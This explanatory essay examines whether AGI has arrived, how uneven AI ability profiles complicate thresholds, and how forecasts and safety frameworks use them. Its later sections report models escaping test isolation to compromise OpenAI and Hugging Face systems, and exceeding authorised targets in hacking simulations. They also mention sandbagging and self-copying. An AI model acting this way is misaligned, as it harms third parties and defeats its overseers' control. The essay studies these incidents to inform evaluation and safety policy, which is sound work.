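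They consider three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence: adequate conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading language models have provided the first two, and that few people provide the third.

Their best argument is that it's unfair to hold AI to a stricter standard than people. We credit people with general intelligence after talking to them or seeing their work, without testing every ability, and we don't expect one person to match the best specialist in every field. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They say clear cases don't need one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

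Several philosophers objected to the *Nature* piece in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that it bases its definition on what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin argued that when we infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, we also rely on knowing that they are human. A giant table of prepared answers could produce the same conversation without any intelligence.

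Maudlin asked whether a machine is intelligent at all, but his argument also applies to breadth. We can be almost certain that someone who wins an olympiad medal can count the apples in a bowl, because we know a great deal about which abilities people have together. We can't assume the same of a model. The Yale Review also contrasts people, in whom one skill often predicts similar skills, with AI systems, which can excel at one problem and fail at a similar one. It is therefore fair to ask for more evidence from a machine, including results on tasks that models tend to do badly. The expert tier consists mostly of tasks they do well.

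Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, accepts much of the *Nature* argument but adds "jagged" to the name, because models match experts on some cognitive tasks and fail others. "Jagged" is a reasonable description, but it doesn't settle whether the failures are serious enough that the systems shouldn't be called AGI.

### Proposals to stop using the term

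Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. A single term for all of them was useful when AI systems were narrow, because every version of AGI was far more capable than those systems. Today's systems meet some people's definitions but not others'. One person may use "AGI" for a chatbot with tools, while another means a system that could run civilisation without humans.

Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters and explaining why. The milestone could be AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Naming it would prevent a lot of confusion. But each milestone is itself a threshold, so the proposal replaces one vague threshold with several more specific ones.

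In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that human intelligence is general. The team, which includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and that we don't notice our blind spots. We call the chess champion Magnus Carlsen brilliant because we compare him with other people, but ordinary computers play far better.

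Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

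Goldfeder and colleagues may be right about the word "general", but a target can be useful even if its name is inaccurate. A system that could do everything a well-educated adult can do would matter a great deal, whether or not adults are truly general. They anticipate this reply and argue that a misleading name can still narrow the field's goals, for instance by leading researchers to build systems that imitate people.

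They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also fill gaps in human ability. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. But a system might learn programming quickly and laundry slowly, so its learning speeds could be uneven too. People would also have to agree on which tasks are important, which is much like agreeing on which work is economically valuable.

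Todd argues that human breadth is a natural threshold for general intelligence. An AI with narrower abilities than people is a tool that makes them more productive. An AI that can do almost everything a person can could act independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy. The change may be gradual in practice, since a system that lacks a few abilities could still work independently in many jobs.

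### AGI as a floor with spikes above it

Morris and colleagues keep the term AGI but treat it as a capability floor, the level a system reaches or exceeds in every ability measured. A system can also have spikes, which are abilities above that floor. For example, a system whose weakest ability is at the 60th percentile has its floor there, even if it is at the 99th percentile in mathematics.

A threshold based on a system's weakest abilities, its floor, can still allow for an uneven profile. Morris and colleagues argue that spikes in ability probably have limited effects if the floor is very low, because even an excellent mathematician needs some memory and planning to get much done. They also accept that a very jagged system could transform parts of society before its floor reaches the level of AGI, so information about the floor can't replace information about the spikes.

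Requiring a minimum in every ability is also stricter than the original levels, which required good performance only on most tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* comes closer to requiring such a minimum. It predicts that a significant weakness in even one of its ten abilities would probably stop a system from doing some real tasks that most people can do.

Fourati considers a strict minimum impractical for tracking progress because the score rises only when the weakest ability improves. A model could get much better at nine other abilities without changing its score. That is a good reason not to use the minimum as the only measure of progress, but it doesn't make the minimum a bad test of whether a system has reached a threshold.

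Measurement error is a bigger problem. Suppose a system's true score is above the threshold in all ten abilities by one standard error, the typical size of the random error in a test score. It has an 84% chance of passing each test, but only about an 18% chance of passing all ten if the errors are independent. With a margin of two standard errors, the chance of passing all ten rises to about 79%. Testers therefore need either precise tests or a rule that allows for error, such as retesting an ability after a narrow failure.

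### The argument from jaggedness

The argument against a single threshold is that AI abilities don't rise together, and that a single threshold makes sense only if they do.

Studies of many models seem to contradict the claim that abilities improve separately. In these studies, researchers look for a general factor, a single underlying score that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Krakauer notes that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities someone has. By that standard, AI models look more general than people.

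| Group | Number of models | Number of tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac's sample | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Models tracked by Artificial Analysis | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer's sample | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer's sample, allowing for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| People | | Varies | 40–60% |

The figure for 156 models comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which suggests that many popular tests measure the same thing. A smaller analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated only moderately with the other two, at 0.43 and 0.51.

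Part of the general factor arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of Krakauer's five tests. Psychologists would get a similar effect by pooling five-year-olds with twelve-year-olds, because older children do better on most tests. After Krakauer removed the average trend over time, one factor still explained 77% of the remaining variation, so release date doesn't fully explain the correlation between tests.

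Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general factor and checking how the remaining scores were related. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But all five tests contributed about equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores had to add up to roughly zero, which by itself forces the average correlation close to −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. For example, difficult mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated, though 19 models are too few to be confident about such patterns.

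### Why a general factor allows jagged profiles

As the earlier example of mathematics and visual puzzles showed, one number can capture the differences *between* models even when each model is very uneven. A simple formula shows why:

score = a + b × G + e

Here G is the model's general score, b is how strongly a test depends on G, and e is whatever G doesn't explain. The term a is the average score of all the models on that test. If scores are relative to people, a might be high for mathematics and very low for mental rotation. Before looking for a general factor, Krakauer subtracts each test's average across models. This is standard practice, but it removes a, and with it any strengths and weaknesses that the models share.

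The next table shows three invented models, with scores in human standard deviations above or below the average adult.

| | Mathematics | Reading | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Middle model | +1 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Newer model | +2 | +1.5 | −1 |

Each model scores one standard deviation higher than the last on every test, so the correlations are perfect and one factor explains all the variation. Yet the newer model would be at about the 98th percentile of adults in mathematics and the 16th in mental rotation, so abilities that rise together across models can still be at very different levels within one model.

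This also shows that a single threshold requires a reliable relationship between abilities, not equal scores. If the pattern in the table continued, a model with +3 in mathematics would have 0 in mental rotation. Anyone who knew this could set the threshold at +3 in mathematics and be confident that a model above it was at least average in all three abilities.

For real models, that relationship isn't reliable enough. If a general factor explains 90% of the variation, predicting a test score from it leaves a typical error of about 0.32 standard deviations, the square root of the unexplained 10%. If it explains only 64%, as it did for the latest group in Krakauer's analysis, the error is 0.6. On a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, these errors would be about 6 and 12 points.

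More importantly, the estimates cover only the abilities tested. Krakauer's five tests cover general knowledge, school mathematics, harder mathematics, programming and science, but not mental rotation, counting objects in photographs or learning from practice. A strong factor among mostly academic tests is little help in predicting abilities like these. The relationship between abilities can also change with a new model or better memory, as OpenAI's rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

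### People are uneven too

One reply to the argument from jaggedness is that people also have strengths and weaknesses, and nobody thinks this stops them from being generally intelligent. Research on children supports the claim that human abilities are uneven. Most of the autistic children in the Sally-Anne study had a specific difficulty with the belief question, and it would be absurd to conclude from this that they lacked general intelligence.

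Children's strengths can also bring weaknesses. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners, partly because their minds are changing so fast. She concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines.

Most psychologists accept that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but they disagree about the reason. Some propose a single underlying capacity, such as faster mental processing. Others propose mutualism, in which growth in one ability during childhood aids growth in others. A child with a large vocabulary may understand more of a mathematics lesson, and what the child learns there may then help in other subjects. Under this account, test scores would become correlated even without a single general ability.

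If mutualism is right, it may help explain why people's profiles are less extreme than models'. A child uses the same memory, vision and language in nearly everything they learn, whereas a company can give a model a huge amount of practice in mathematics and very little in following tangled lines. This is only a possible explanation, since training in one skill can improve others in models too.

A rough calculation shows how uneven people are. Suppose people's scores on ten abilities follow bell curves and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. One general factor would then explain 55% of the variation, which is within the range usually found in people. On any two of the abilities, about a third of people would have scores at least one standard deviation apart. Only about one person in 370 would have a gap of at least three standard deviations, which is roughly the gap between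 Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics and visual puzzle scores in the earlier example. Morris and colleagues chose that example to illustrate jaggedness, so the gap isn't typical for a model.

Under the same assumptions, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten abilities. The reply is therefore right that most adults would fail a threshold that demands good performance in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a score of 100% on their own standard represents someone highly proficient in every area they test, not just someone with a college degree.

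Human unevenness is a reason to lower the floor, not to abandon it. If the floor were at the 10th percentile for each ability, about 60% of people would meet it on all ten. A model that was superhuman at mathematics but worse than nearly every adult at keeping track of hidden objects would still fail, because it would lack an ability almost everyone has.

### Which thresholds survive

An uneven profile defeats a threshold for general intelligence if applying it means using strong scores to make assumptions about weak or untested abilities. It is a much smaller problem for thresholds based on testing each ability or measuring an effect directly.

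| Kind of threshold | Does it survive? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average across abilities | No, unless it requires the maximum in each | Can hide a missing ability |
| One proxy test | No | Relies on a relationship with abilities it doesn't test |
| Minimum across listed abilities | Yes | Depends on the list and is sensitive to measurement error |
| Stated real-world effect | Yes | May become clear only late, and doesn't establish breadth |

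An average score can show that models have improved overall, but scoring above a threshold doesn't show that a system has the breadth of human abilities. A single proxy test has the same problem, even if it measures one ability well. ARC Prize itself didn't declare GPT-6 Astra to be AGI after its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The broader ARC Prize standard, that no tasks should remain easy for people but hard for AI, avoids relying on one test. But nobody could confirm that a system had met it, because someone might later find another such task. One odd failure could also keep a very capable system below the threshold indefinitely.

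Requiring a minimum level in every listed ability gives a definite answer if testers fix the list in advance. They would have to justify leaving out physical skills or including musical judgement, because one added ability could turn a pass into a fail. They also need to base the level for each ability on the results of people who took the same tests. This threshold is unsuitable for detecting exceptional abilities that are dangerous or valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to cause a pandemic or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks could arrive before AGI.

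For questions like these, it is better to specify the effect. Fully automating AI research, for instance, doesn't require folding laundry or recognising a melody, so a system with uneven abilities might do it, and doing it wouldn't prove that the system had human breadth. Economic effects are harder to specify because prices change. If AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work may become a smaller share of the economy, which would change what "most economically valuable work" means.

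Effects can also be difficult to measure before they are obvious. Todd suggests a precise test for automated AI research, which is whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using AI than if it fired all its human researchers. No company is likely to try this, but one could run similar small projects with only people, only AI, and both together, then compare how much they achieve. Small projects might miss the value of human judgement over several years, so success in them would be evidence that the threshold was near but wouldn't prove that a company had passed it.

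## Using ability profiles in forecasts and safety rules

Forecasters, lawmakers and AI companies all need thresholds for judging when something important has changed. Many AGI forecasts depend on a threshold for general intelligence. Most safety rules don't, and a recent test of hacking ability shows why that matters.

### AGI questions and their criteria

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a well-known question about when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

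- It reliably passes as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who use text, images and audio and do their best to unmask it.
- With suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a complicated model car.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

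The forecasting question stays open until one system meets every condition, so strengths can't make up for weaknesses. An AI that had taken over most scientific research would still leave the question open if it couldn't assemble a model car. That condition may well be the last one met. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is good at picking up objects from a table when it controls a robot, but still has trouble with precise contact and long tasks, and assembling a model car involves both.

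Metaculus also has an easier question, about "weakly general" AI. Among other conditions, the system must score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly been trained on more than that, so it could fail this condition even if it could prove open conjectures.

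Unevenness also changes the odds when a forecast depends on several abilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four conditions a 70% chance of being met by 2030. If the abilities behind them rose together, the chance of meeting all four would also be 70%. If they were independent, it would be only 24%, while the chance of meeting at least one would be 99%. Real abilities fall somewhere between these extremes. A forecaster who assumes that abilities rise together will therefore overestimate the chance of meeting all the conditions and underestimate the chance of meeting at least one.

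The next table gives an invented history of AI in which each milestone requires one more ability than the last.

| Milestone | Ability it adds | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Professional programming | Programming | 2026 |
| Automated AI research | Research judgement | 2029 |
| Any desk job | Everyday vision and social understanding | 2032 |
| Any job | Skilled work with the hands | 2037 |

Four forecasters could each pick a different year from this table as the arrival of AGI, and each would be right by their own definition.

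### Surveys and scenarios

Expert surveys are very sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. Uneven AI abilities alone can't explain this gap, and much of it probably comes from how people respond to the two words. The survey also predates reasoning models, so it is too old to serve as a current forecast.

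Scenarios often use narrower milestones. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, followed later that year by AI that outperforms the best AI researchers. In their scenario, the first milestone speeds up progress towards later ones. If so, the gaps in the invented table might shrink quickly, because automated researchers could work on the weaknesses in vision and robotics without rest. But robots have to handle real objects in real time, which limits how fast anyone can test them.

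A model could speed up AI development without being generally competent. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research, so a model that excels at programming could speed up the work even if it had few good research ideas.

Morris and colleagues also predict that very uneven systems may mostly help workers, because people remain valuable wherever AI is weak. Systems with more even abilities may have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. Nobody has properly tested this hypothesis, but if it is right, AI's average score could rise steadily while its effect on jobs arrives all at once.

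Forecasters should choose a milestone based on the consequence they care about. Toner, for example, links fully automated AI research to a possible explosion in AI progress, and links AI that is as adaptable as people to massive job losses. Someone worried about an explosion in AI progress learns little from a question that can't resolve until a robot has built a model car.

### Which rules use a general-intelligence line

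Under the contract terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or in 2030, whichever came first. If a system's abilities were uneven, the panel's verdict would depend heavily on how it defined AGI. The four academics who wrote in *Nature* might have verified AGI in early 2026, while a panel that required full marks in all ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues would have refused.

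The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks but don't have to match people. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have stricter duties, including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

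A common rule of thumb for training is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Doubling the amount of text would put it well over. This threshold is useful because a company can estimate the figure before training starts, and poor test results can't lower it. But the figure doesn't measure what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that better memory features can greatly improve a model's performance without extra training.

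The main AI companies set thresholds by dangerous capability. Morris and colleagues note that these frameworks focus on spikes, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with two levels, High and Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way, but OpenAI still used the Critical level when it rated new models in November.

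| Rule or agreement | What triggers it | Does it need a general-intelligence line? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 terms | Experts verify AGI | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Usually more than 10²⁵ calculations in training | No, though the model must have a wide range of uses |
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical ability in a tracked category | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Specified help with weapons of mass destruction, or automated AI research | No |
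| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Specified abilities in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | No |

The thresholds for AI research come closest to a threshold for general ability, because replacing a researcher takes many abilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, though that still leaves out many human abilities.

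A rule that lists dangerous capabilities can miss a danger that isn't on the list. The companies' lists also differ. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. OpenAI keeps a second list of possible dangers that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, including models that deliberately underperform on tests or copy themselves without permission.

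Safety rules may again use a single general scale. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits to how far future systems can exceed human abilities. To judge when a model reaches a limit, companies would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. The proposal does not set the exact limit. Perplexity has much the same weakness as training compute, because two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in hacking ability. A general measure like this is better for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe.

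### A model that can break into a network but misreads everyday scenes

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows why the choice of threshold matters. The institute is a British government body that tests leading AI models, and Zero Energy is its hardest simulated company network. Its designers followed many standard security practices and, unlike in earlier networks, did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra broke in without human help in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

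Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The institute turned off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public version of the model.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
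- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The test therefore doesn't establish that Astra could enter a well-defended company from outside, or avoid detection once inside. The number of runs also limits what the test shows, since a model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed 11 times in a row about one time in 20. But even that rate would be alarming at such a low price. Astra's successes took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

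Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that the same model scored about 54% on the intuitive visual test described earlier, nearly 40 points below people. A rule that applied only to models matching typical adults in every ability would therefore not have covered this model, even though it could break into a hardened network.

OpenAI's capability threshold did identify the model's cybersecurity ability. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out this level, and increased its testing of safeguards before it was certain. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached this level, three months before the institute published its results, which support the rating.

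The EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would probably have covered Astra too, but it wouldn't have set Astra apart from much earlier models, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already exceeded it in 2023. The threshold can require a company to look for dangerous abilities, but it can't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy, from a successor that passed every time.

Astra's abilities are uneven even within hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none of the hardest, labeled "Elite". It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels predicted its performance imperfectly.

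OpenAI also checked whether Astra's scores came from familiarity with old security flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On a new version with flaws from June to August 2026, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The drop could reflect memorised flaws, harder new ones or both. Familiarity alone doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol, since Astra was well ahead on both versions. But its 100% score clearly overstates what it can do with flaws it has never seen.

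### Whether basic weaknesses limit danger

Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven abilities could make an AI system either less or more dangerous. An uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan across several domains, so it would still depend on people to fill the gaps. That would lower the risk of people losing control of it. But a system with superhuman skills and little common sense could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. The researchers call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure of Jewish legend.

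The right answer depends on whether the dangerous task requires the weak ability. If each step of a five-step plan has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan works 59% of the time. The next table shows what happens if the AI is bad at one step.

| How the AI handles its weak step | Chance that the step succeeds | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 7% |
| Up to 20 attempts | 88% | 58% |
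| A person does the step instead | 90% | 59% |

A weakness therefore gives much less protection when failed attempts have no consequences or someone is willing to help. On Zero Energy, no security team responded to failed attempts. But *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that in the physical world, safety limits, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time meant the model could no longer easily make up for mistakes by taking extra steps. An AI's clumsiness may thus be a real obstacle when it acts alone in a laboratory, but it would be much less of one when the AI advises a person with good hands.

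An AI system's poor vision is unlikely to limit its hacking ability much. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) finds that Astra and similar systems still have larger gaps in tasks such as precise geometry and faithful reconstruction of a scene, but an intruder in a computer network works mostly with text and code and rarely needs either of these skills.

### What real incidents suggest

Some incidents look like the Golem Problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models got past controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Astra was not involved.

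Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. A model doesn't need exceptional ability to cause an incident if a system is poorly secured.

These events are still weak evidence that a lack of common sense was the cause. A model may fail to realise that a system is off limits, which is a gap in understanding that a profile might reveal. But it may also realise this and carry on because of how it tends to behave, and better understanding wouldn't fix that.

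Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in simulations by the AI Security Institute, Astra went beyond its assignment in about 12% of runs, but in only 0.4% when the instructions stated the limit. This comparison helps separate the ability to respect a stated limit, which the model nearly always did, from the ability to infer one that most people might take for granted, which it did less well. Human security testers would have to do the same task before anyone could call this a failure of common sense.

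Astra did better in OpenAI's own test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. The gap between 0% and 12% probably comes from differences between the tests, so neither figure is a general rate of bad behaviour.

Attacks by criminals are evidence that safety rules should not rely on AI's need for human help. In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software patches. But by November, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quoted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access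 to commercial ones, and they exploited no new weaknesses.

The AI in these attacks still depended on people, who were willing to provide what it lacked. A system's weaknesses may make it less likely to escape human control while doing little to stop someone from misusing it. The attacks also show that harm can increase without a new spike in ability if existing abilities become cheaper and easier to use.

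### What developmental tests can add now

Methods from child development research are already useful for checking tests of dangerous abilities. When a model fails such a test, the safety of a decision based on the result may depend on whether the model lacks the ability or merely failed to show it. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy, a hard test network, with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Testers could first give a model an easy network with the same tools and time limits. If it failed that too, they could learn little about its hacking ability from its failure on the hard one.

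Matched pairs, such as the comparison between stated and unstated limits, can also test the kind of understanding that makes a system safe to work with. Testers could go further and ask a model whether a system's owner would approve of an action, then observe in a separate run whether the model takes that action. A model that correctly says the owner would object but acts anyway has a different problem from one that answers incorrectly, and may need a different remedy.

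No study has established that a low score on tests of object permanence, counting or false beliefs predicts real-world harm. Morris and colleagues call for research into how measures of unevenness relate to real risks, and acknowledge that it may be hard to tell whether a strength or weakness on a cognitive test will carry over to practical tasks. Until such research exists, a regulator has no basis for approving or banning a model because of its results on these tests.

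Establishing a link between test scores and incidents would be difficult. With 20 models, a correlation would have to be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant, and 20 models from a handful of companies aren't fully independent. Newer models also tend to have higher scores, more users and access to more tools, so a simple correlation could make better vision look dangerous. Researchers would need to compare models with similar general ability and similar uses, count incidents per hour of work, and have companies report incidents consistently. Several of the best-documented cases come from security tests, so they partly reflect how much each company tests and discloses.

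### Reading a profile before making a decision

The first thing to check in an ability profile is its date. In April 2026, the institute reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had solved a much harder one. Defences planned around the April result would have been out of date within the year. Any rule that relies on a profile should therefore set a date for repeating the tests, and new memory features or tools should be a reason to repeat them sooner.

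A test result describes the setup that was tested. Testing without safeguards is the right way to estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, or what a user could do after getting around the protections. Decision-makers need results with the safeguards on to judge ordinary public use. Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish the profile of a model from that of a whole system, including its tools and interface. A poor visual score for the model alone may not apply to a product that adds a specialised vision program.

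How uncertainty should affect a decision depends on which mistake is worse. An error of a few points in Astra's visual score wouldn't change the conclusion that it is far below people, but a similar error could matter a lot for a dangerous ability near a threshold. If missing the danger would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, it makes sense to act when tests can't rule the ability out, as OpenAI did with Astra.

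Finally, a score is useful only if the ability it measures matters to the risk. A bank deciding how quickly to fix its software should pay close attention to Zero Energy and can largely ignore Astra's visual score. A care home considering a robot should pay more attention to the visual score than to Zero Energy. Astra scored 46.1% on the visual test's questions about social situations, compared with 89.1% for people, which is a good reason to try the robot under close supervision before trusting it to notice that a resident needs help.
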